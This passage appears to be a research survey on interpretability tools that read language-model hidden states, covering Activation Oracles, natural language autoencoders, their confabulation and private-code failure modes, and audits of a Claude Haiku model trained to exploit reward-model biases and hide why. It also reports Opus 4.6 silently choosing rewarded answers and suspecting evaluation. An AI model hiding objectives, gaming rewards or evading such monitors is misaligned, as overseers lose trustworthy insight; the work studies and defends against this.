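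In June 2026 they replaced these questions with new ones based on the subject model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question has to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the subject model's hidden states on that text. For example, if the first part ends just before the model identifies a mistake, the question could be about what it is about to reconsider. Sonnet has no access to the hidden states, so it can only guess which questions are answerable from them.

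They also changed the text for context prediction from web pages to the subject model's own reasoning. How that reasoning continues depends on the model's own computation, so the oracle has a better chance of finding the answer in the model's states. When the text is a web page written by someone else, the states may contain little about the continuation beyond what the earlier text suggests.

The table lists the gain from each change on the team's benchmark, where 0 is chance.

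| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| New questions in place of LatentQA | 0.066 |
| The model's own reasoning in place of web text | 0.030 |
| States from layer 22 in place of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Five neighbouring layers in place of one | 0.05 |
| Twice the injection strength | Small |

All the changes together raised the score by 0.191. The first two changes overlap because the new questions are also based on the model's own reasoning, so their separate effects are uncertain. A score for the specificity of the answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in ability marginal but say the oracle is substantially more pleasant to use.

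Their attempts to train the oracle further mostly failed. Training on narrow tasks brought it level with linear probes but never significantly above them. Preference training was unstable and often reduced the answers to a few patterns, while reinforcement learning raised some scores and lowered others. The main obstacle was the language model used as a judge, which couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. This is the original supervision problem again, because a judge with no information about what a hidden state contains can reward an answer only for sounding right.

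The team suggests training oracles on states from fine-tuned models. This might make the oracles better at detecting what fine-tuning changed, but it could also have a downside. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and stresses that a state can represent a concept that the oracle fails to put into words.

### Answers that can be traced to concepts

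An Activation Oracle doesn't show which parts of a hidden state led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, add a step that makes this easier to check. Before the reading model receives a state $a$, an encoder reduces it to a short list of active concepts:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores the state against 32,768 concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector for injection. The encoder doesn't receive the question as input, so its selection of concepts can't be tailored to a particular answer.

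The encoder and the reading model first train together on web text. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processes 32 tokens, the encoder reads the states of the last 16, and the reading model predicts the 16 tokens that follow. The reading model then learns to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. For these questions, the researchers kept only conversations where the subject model's answers consistently reflected that assumption. The resulting labels are better supervision than known properties of the text because they depend on how the subject model behaves.

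On questions about gender and age, which were not in its training data, the system did about as well as a LatentQA reader that received the full hidden states. It did better at recognising some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. When the harmful request was disguised as a dream, it recognised the jailbreak 50% of the time, while every other method was below 30%. On another jailbreak, the 16 concepts left out too much information, and removing the encoder more than tripled the score.

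Huang and colleagues also injected known concepts into the subject model, as in Lindsey's experiment. The reading model named a directly relevant concept much more often than the subject model did when asked about its own thoughts, even though the reading model was never trained on steered states. Since the reading model could find the concept in the subject model's hidden states, some of the subject model's failures may be failures to report a concept that those states represent.

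The list of concepts is most useful when an answer is surprising. The subject model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the reading model's answers mentioned legal liability about half of the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. The researchers count this as independent support, but the same description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts. Checking how often it is active on harmless requests would help settle this.

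A second case is more convincing. When the subject model wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, the reading model's answers mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which is causal evidence that the subject model was using this information.

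### Yes-or-no questions and a reader inside the model

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can also understate how well an oracle distinguishes the two answers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its score for "yes" relative to "no" was usually higher when the right answer was "yes". A random "yes" case had a higher score than a random "no" case 83% of the time (an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance).

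Researchers can therefore learn more from an oracle by comparing the scores of the possible answers than by reading its reply. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with an oracle trained on the original recipe. It asks the oracle whether the subject model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, presents the two options in both orders, and averages the difference in their scores to reduce the effect of any tendency to favour the option mentioned last.

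*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an oracle with a reader that needs no injection. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant, and trained it to answer questions about the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and processes the same conversation, so it can attend to the assistant's keys and values at every layer, whereas an oracle receives only the states that a researcher copies into its prompt. The training answers come largely from the assistant's behaviour. For example, the observer predicts how the assistant will respond to a prompt, and sampled responses provide the correct answer.

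The comparison covered sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and two other behaviours. The table gives the average AUROC when each method answered without reasoning first.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| More capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the assistant | 0.776 |

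The oracle did slightly worse than a model that saw only the text. This oracle was a newer one, from Choi and colleagues' 2026 work on scaling oracles to models with trillions of parameters, so the original recipe's shortcomings don't fully explain the result. But the averages cover only one subject model, and the test for cheating had only 40 examples.

The researchers attribute part of the observer's lead to its access to the assistant's internal computation. Two larger models trained on the same questions without that access scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Both scored well below the model that read transcripts without this training, so the training may have suited the larger models badly or even made them worse. The internal access therefore probably helps less than the gap between them and the observer suggests.

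## Reading models trained to reconstruct the hidden state

Training a question-answering reader requires questions with known answers, which are hardest to get for the things researchers most want to know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, is trained without them. One model, the activation verbalizer, describes a hidden state in words, and a second, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Both are trained to reduce the error in the rebuilt state. The verbalizer is a reading model, like an Activation Oracle, but its prompt is always the same request to describe the injected vector.

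### The loss and the fraction of variance explained

Write $V$ for the reading model, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for a description that $V$ writes of a hidden state $h$. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

Both vectors have length 1 in this comparison, so only direction counts. To make the loss easier to interpret, the team converts it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

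$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The NLAs for Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of what guessing the average would give. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5, an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 has an error of 0.15, which puts the rebuilt state about 22 degrees from the original. FVE measures how close the rebuilt vector is to the original, not how much of the description is true or how much of the model's computation it covers.

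A higher FVE doesn't always mean a more useful NLA either. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained known information. Within each training run, performance on these tests improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

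### The warm start

Both models begin as copies of the subject model, with the reconstructor cut off at the source layer. Training them together from the start doesn't work well. The reading model has never received a middle-layer state in place of a token embedding, so it writes nonsense, and the reconstructor has nothing useful to learn from. In some early runs the text stayed garbled even as FVE rose.

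The team therefore starts with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points and save the hidden state of the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each cut-off text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list includes the need to finish the name "Joseon". The reading model learns to produce this list from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the list. After this training, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

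Claude has no access to the hidden states, so its lists are guesses based on the text. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly web-style text because they hoped Claude's guesses would be less biased there than for chats with an assistant. The lists also set a style of short paragraphs with topic headings, which lasts through the rest of training.

### Training the two models together

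After the warm start, each training step uses a new batch of hidden states. The reading model samples several descriptions of each state, and the reconstructor turns every description back into a vector. Updating the reconstructor is simple because the description is its input and the original state is the correct output. Each update is one step of ordinary regression to reduce the squared error.

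The reading model needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words, so the error can't be traced back through them to its weights in the usual way. Each description gets the reward $-\|h - R(z)\|^2$, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely. The open-model NLAs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several descriptions of the same state. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the two average ones contribute nothing to the update.

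Training also penalizes the reading model for drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start. FVE then grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes longer. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

### Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles

Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The reading model and the reconstructor are both low-rank adapters on Qwen3-8B, and the hidden states come from a layer halfway through the model. For the warm start, Chalnev used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and token prediction instead of Claude's lists, then trained with GRPO for 4,000 steps.

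The rebuilt states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, or 0.4 here, which corresponds to an FVE of at most 0.6. This was enough to tell states apart: when Chalnev described and rebuilt 1,000 states, the original closest to each rebuilt state was the correct one 95.7% of the time.

The descriptions were much less accurate about details. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. For sums with two-digit answers, a linear probe could always read the answer's first digit from the state, but the description included that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the full answer. The reading model had learned to reconstruct states fairly well without mentioning the digit, even though the state clearly contained it. Chalnev concludes that the method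 rewards guesses about the surrounding text more than good descriptions of the state.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in their loss requires the text to be readable or to have any connection in meaning with the hidden state. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a short proof. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps texts for other texts and can be undone. Apply it to everything the reading model writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before doing anything else:

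$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The rebuilt states are identical, so every reconstruction score is too. For example, if $\sigma$ swapped "rewarded" and "penalised", a person would read the opposite of the original meaning, but FVE would stay the same. The proof shows that no FVE, however high, guarantees a description that people can trust. It doesn't show that training produces such swaps, and the warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely because both models begin with ordinary English.

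A more realistic problem is that a description can identify a state without explaining it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the word list. If so, a false account of what the state does could replace the second part, and the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

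In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with a normal warm start and one with a warm start for which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each claim in the trained NLAs' descriptions fitted the source text.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
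|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but it left the second NLA's claims almost entirely false and made the first NLA's claims less plausible than they were at the start.

A likely explanation is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a small part of each description. Even when told to make everything up, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA that Zhang and Turner trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's lists, which covers the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also help if their general theme is close to the source text's.

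Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start text. The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it was the same for every state and took up space in a text limited to 150 tokens. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps. A false statement can still survive training if it varies consistently with the state, because it then carries information that helps reconstruction.

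*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested claims in the descriptions from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing each with a false alternative and reconstructing the state. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. That figure is a lower bound, because the method also misses information the state is known to contain. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction but rewording them did not, so the reconstruction score seems to depend much more on a description's gist than on its specific facts.

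### Information that the loss doesn't reward

The loss can also fail to reward a description for being informative and true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this for a perfect reconstructor. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the states that could have led to the description $z$. If every state has length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

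$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$$

Suppose a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The four directions average to zero, so without a description the error is 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and training would not reward the reading model for writing it.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state along with the description, and rewards the describer and reconstructor together for removing the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to show that the state points right. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with fewer writing defects and slower growth in false claims than the ordinary method. Because it still rewards predicting the state rather than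 describing it truthfully, it reduces the problem without removing its cause.

### Tests for hidden codes

If the objective doesn't require plain English, the two models could develop a private code, in which word order or punctuation carries information to the reconstructor that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. Shuffling the bullet points, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French should keep its meaning but destroy a code that depends on exact wording. All three caused only small drops, which didn't grow as training went on. Shortening each description to two or three sentences and removing its contradictions each caused a large drop, but both changes also remove information.

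This is good evidence against a code in the wording or layout, but it can't rule out a code in the claims themselves. If the reading model always wrote "Sarah" for a state about Alice, and the reconstructor had learned that this meant Alice, the name would survive shuffling, paraphrase and translation.

A better test for that kind of code is to give the descriptions to a reconstructor that never trained with the reading model. Dingeto did this with small models and template stories whose facts were all known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. In one run, the description stated a fact that the subject model hadn't reached yet, and the reconstructor relied on it. With an independent reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. The codes disappeared when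 Dingeto trained the subject model to keep the relevant facts easy to read, but an auditor usually can't retrain the model under study.

Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between Anthropic's released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's reconstructor worked about as well on the Qwen descriptions as Qwen's own did. On the Gemma descriptions, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's on some tests, which suggests that the Gemma pair had developed some private conventions.

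A greater weakness than those conventions was that the descriptions were good at showing which conversation a state came from but poor at separating a true account of it from a similar false one. For each conversation, Denamganaï had a language model write one true account and eight false ones that changed a claim or two. Another model then tried to pick the true account, using either the transcript or the NLA's description as evidence. Its score was the share of the possible improvement over a baseline in which the evidence came from an unrelated conversation. With the transcript it scored 92–100%, but with the NLA's description it scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the false accounts came from other conversations instead, monitors using Qwen's NLA scored 58–74%. Nothing in training rewards distinguishing a true account from a similar false one, because the loss never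 compares a description with a close alternative.

### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor has a second use. Because it turns any text into a hidden state, a researcher can make a steering vector by editing a description, with no need for contrasting prompts. The researcher rebuilds a state from the original description and another from the edited one, then subtracts:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edit}}) - R(z_{\text{orig}})$$

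$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other mostly cancels whatever the two descriptions share, including much of the error that the reconstructor makes on both. Adding the difference to the real state also keeps whatever the description left out. Replacing the state with the rebuilt one would lose that information, which may be partly why replacement failed in Opus 4.6.

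In the rhyme experiment with Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description of the line break, and injected $\Delta$ only at that token. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

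About half of the attempts failed, often with partly incoherent completions such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Even the successful completions are a little odd, because "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", which ends the first line. The injection may have changed the word the model planned to end on, or it may just have made "mouse" more likely everywhere, enough to override the rhyme. The team acknowledges the second possibility, because the edited description contains "mouse".

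Their other experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward for even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number. Without the code, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token, the bracket that closes the line of code. They averaged the vectors from five edited descriptions, injected the average at that token and repeated the process ten times.

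The injection made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the model had not broken down. The edit added no word for "odd", so a push towards particular words can't easily explain the change. The team concludes that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. This would show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer. More simply, the vector could have erased the reward without conveying a penalty, since Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers when there is no reward. A random vector would be unlikely to do the same. Asking for any number at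 all would be a better test, because only a penalty should then make the model avoid even ones.

The underlying behaviour is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt or the reward size altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the team couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The most practical test used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models. Its developers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which lists 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate in its recipes.

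Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents unable to search the model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases.

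How much NLAs helped depended on which training data the agents could search. When agents could search all of it, NLAs still raised the success rate. When they could search only the first stage, which contained the Oxford documents, plain search worked well and NLAs added nothing. These agents did better than those with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages and looked there first. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic data as the NLA didn't reliably help in any condition. NLAs helped connect a behaviour to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

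The agent had no access to the training data, and the texts used to train the NLA didn't include it, but the NLA's weights began as a copy of the audited model. The NLA had therefore already learned about the Oxford study, and sometimes named it. Some of those mentions could come from the NLA's memory, with the hidden state serving only as a cue. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since both sources reveal it. It matters more for the claim that the model was thinking about reward-model biases while it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

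A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single audit, though an auditor could run many and check each lead. In related work on simpler secrets, *Verbalizing Activation Differences* applies NLAs to the difference between each Taboo model's hidden states and those of the original model. The descriptions recover the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

### What an NLA costs

Training an NLA involves warm-starting two models and then training both with reinforcement learning. For Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Developers may not have to repeat this for every version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between versions of Claude, though they didn't study this carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports that NLAs also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of the subject model, and that reconstruction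 quality dropped noticeably only in the largest model tested.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. The team considers this about the practical limit. Longer transcripts have to be sampled, and monitoring every token during a training run isn't feasible, though a probe or sparse autoencoder might use little enough compute to do so.

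Shorter descriptions would help. *NLA explanations can be shortened* describes NLAs trained with a length penalty, which tended to write cut-down versions of the original explanations. Zhang and Turner's result with only the final paragraph also suggests that much of the text could be removed with little reduction in FVE. However, an auditor might most want to read the parts that matter least for reconstruction.

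### Unprompted descriptions and answers to questions

An unprompted description can reveal something that researchers would be unlikely to ask an Activation Oracle about. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

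Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted statement is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles confidently make things up when pressed for specifics. NLAs also make things up, but the researcher's suspicion doesn't influence what they make up.

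The same argument applies to asking the subject model directly. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Asking it afterwards might produce a similar pattern, but the question would let the model combine clues that it hadn't combined while working, and a deceptive model could lie. Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA result could also reflect something simpler, such as the artificial style or formatting of benchmark problems.

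An unprompted description may leave out what the researcher needs. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model stated it in writing. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The absence of a topic from an NLA's descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't thinking about it.

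Teaching an NLA to answer questions could provide both advantages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 reading model at four points in its training and fine-tuned each version on the LatentQA questions. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the questions alone, so learning to describe hidden states helps with answering questions about them. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and the version taken straight after the warm start sometimes did best.

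Training the reading model to reproduce the tokens before a hidden state, much like context prediction in Activation Oracles, takes less compute and often worked as well. After two or three million such examples, however, the model sometimes repeated the preceding text instead of answering the question. The team doesn't currently recommend NLAs as the most practical starting point for an oracle, but it is cautious about the whole comparison because rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. When asked why the model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about a memorable brand name.

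A reader can also write the description first and answer questions from it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the source text from a hidden state without seeing any question. At first it did worse than readers trained on questions, but after preference training it did better than the best of them. Researchers can also check the text before relying on an answer. The result may not carry over to NLAs, because the model reconstructs the input rather than the hidden state. But it shows that a reader can produce text that answers a question without knowing the question in advance.

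## Whether the answer comes from the injected hidden state

Suppose a researcher injects a hidden state into a reading model, which answers that the subject model thinks the user is a nurse. The researcher can conclude that the subject model represents the user as a nurse only if three premises hold:

- The answer depends on the injected vector.
- It depends on more than nearby text recovered from the vector and the reading model's own knowledge or guesses.
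- The subject model uses the information.

The answer can be correct even if all three are false. The reading model might output "nurse" whatever vector it receives, or it might recover the words "night shift on the ward" and infer "nurse" from them itself.

Anthropic already relies on this kind of inference to some extent. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that investigations of misbehaviour by AI models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning may become a worse guide to what a model was thinking, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

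### Answers that don't need the vector

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on the injected vector is to ask the same question without it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* includes a case study on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Qwen3-32B has information about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, but it gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. The researchers hoped that an Activation Oracle could extract the censored facts from Qwen3-32B's hidden states.

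The oracle revealed censored facts, but did so more readily when the researchers injected nothing. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so its weights already contained the facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened the training that makes Qwen3 avoid these subjects. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 given the conversation as text did about as well as the oracle on most prompts. The researchers tested only three prompts, but the results show that an oracle can give a true and relevant answer without using the hidden state.

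An oracle can also give a wrong answer that doesn't depend on the vector. When the researchers asked the oracle for the answers to arithmetic problems before Qwen3 had written them, it kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. The correct number might still have ranked high among the answers the oracle didn't give, but the researchers didn't test this rigorously.

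Replacing the vector with a state from an unrelated text is a better comparison than leaving it out, because an oracle's training examples normally include a vector and the oracle may behave oddly without one. It would also be a better comparison for SelfIE's relevancy score. Bauer and colleagues call this replacement the swap test and tried rewarding oracles for passing it during reinforcement learning. The test should measure accuracy as well as whether the answer changes, since a reading model could respond to every new vector with a new wrong answer.

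### Text inversion

A reading model might recover the subject model's entire passage verbatim from the injected states, then answer the question as if the passage were in its prompt. If the passage is a scathing film review and the question is whether the review is negative, it answers "yes". This answer is correct, and it depends on the injected states, because states from a favorable review would have led to "no". But the reading model would give the same answer even if the subject model had not detected the reviewer's tone.

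In text inversion, a reading model recovers the text behind the injected state and answers from that text. Text inversion can explain the model's answers even if the model recovers the text imperfectly and without writing it out first. Activation Oracles are likely to use text inversion because most of their training consists of predicting tokens near the injected state.

A perfect inverter is a reading model that recovers the passage from the injected hidden states and answers from the recovered text. To detect one, a test can change the subject model's weights or hidden states while keeping the text the same, or use cases where the two models would give different answers. Harder questions about the passage wouldn't detect it, because the subject model computes its hidden states from the text and its own weights, and a reading model with the same weights could repeat that computation from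 the recovered text.

| Test | Result for the perfect inverter |
|---|---|
| Ask about a property of the passage | Passes |
| Swap in the states of another passage | Passes, because it recovers the new passage |
| Use the same tokens, but change the text before them | Passes if it can recover the earlier text from their states |
| Ask what the subject model will answer when the subject model is about to make a mistake | Fails if the reading model would have answered correctly |
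| Ask about a fact that fine-tuning added to the subject model and the text doesn't mention | Fails, apart from lucky guesses |
| Steer the subject model while keeping the text the same | Fails |

Li and colleagues built an approximate version of this reading model. They trained one model on 8.8 million passages to recover text from the hidden states at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. A second, ordinary copy of Llama then answered questions from the recovered text, such as which country a food comes from. It averaged 64% over six such tasks, compared with 61% for a reading model trained on LatentQA and given states from the same layer. Ordinary Llama also averaged 64% when given the original text. These tasks therefore can't show that the trained reading model does more than recover text, though the results don't prove that it relies on doing so.

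### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues' dataset about fictional people, PersonaQA, provides a fairer test. The subject model learned each person's country of origin and favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game from biographies and interviews that the reading model had not trained on. The reading model received hidden states from a text about one of the people and had to name an attribute. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for each of the three versions of the dataset.

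| Version | Ordinary model with text only | Reading model trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that tend to go with the name | 15% | 33% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 1% | 4% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reading model was mostly guessing from the names. In the first version, its accuracy on country of origin was 72%, but a name is often a good clue to a country, and accuracy fell to 3% when shuffling removed that clue. Its answers for the shuffled version also matched the original attributes better than they matched the attributes the subject model had learned.

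Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment by training the reading model, but not the subject model, on the invented facts. The subject model's hidden states could not have contained these facts, so a faithful reading model would have had nothing to report. Yet the reading model's answers matched the invented facts 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

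Karvonen and colleagues got a more positive result with Activation Oracles. They fine-tuned the subject model on their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people, then gave it only the text "My name is" and a name. The oracles had trained on hidden states from the original model, before it learned anything about these people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reading model to about 14% for the full oracle. Many attribute values belonged to only three to five people, so always giving one of those values would be right 3–5% of the time. Neither the text nor the oracle's weights contained the facts, so the 14% accuracy is good evidence that the oracles read something that fine-tuning had put into the hidden states.

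The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. Its training differed in several ways, and Claude may also have learned the facts differently, so the reason for the higher score is unclear. Adding more training tasks did not significantly change its score.

The 14% could be most of what was readable or only a small part of it, because nobody knows how high an oracle could score on this test. There were too few examples of each attribute to train a probe for comparison. On a related dataset, where Li and colleagues could train one, the probe averaged only 25%. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, which suggests that the facts were not robustly encoded. A model may also retrieve someone's favourite food only when a question calls for it, so the states for a bare name might contain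 little for an oracle to find.

### Vague answers and nearby words

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a language model judge classed 49% of an oracle's 77 answers about Qwen3-32B's reasoning as vague or generic. Specific answers often had the right general idea but the wrong subject. When Qwen3 was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters of "BANANA".

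One test controlled for text inversion by using the same words in two contexts. Qwen3 received either a complete problem or one with a key fact missing, such as a question about a swimming pool's area that omitted its length and width. The researchers found neutral phrases that fitted its reasoning in both contexts, such as "That means we only need to", and injected the phrases' hidden states. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions of a phrase in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

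The oracle failed to distinguish the two contexts, but the hidden states may be part of the reason. If Qwen3 didn't detect the gap, its states may have contained no information about it. A probe that could tell the two sets of states apart would show that they contained information the oracle failed to use.

The researchers also asked the oracle why Qwen3 was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 examples without changing the tokens whose hidden states they injected. In one example, Qwen3 had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but "units digit" appeared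 just before the injected tokens. Every correct update in the experiment repeated a nearby keyword like this.

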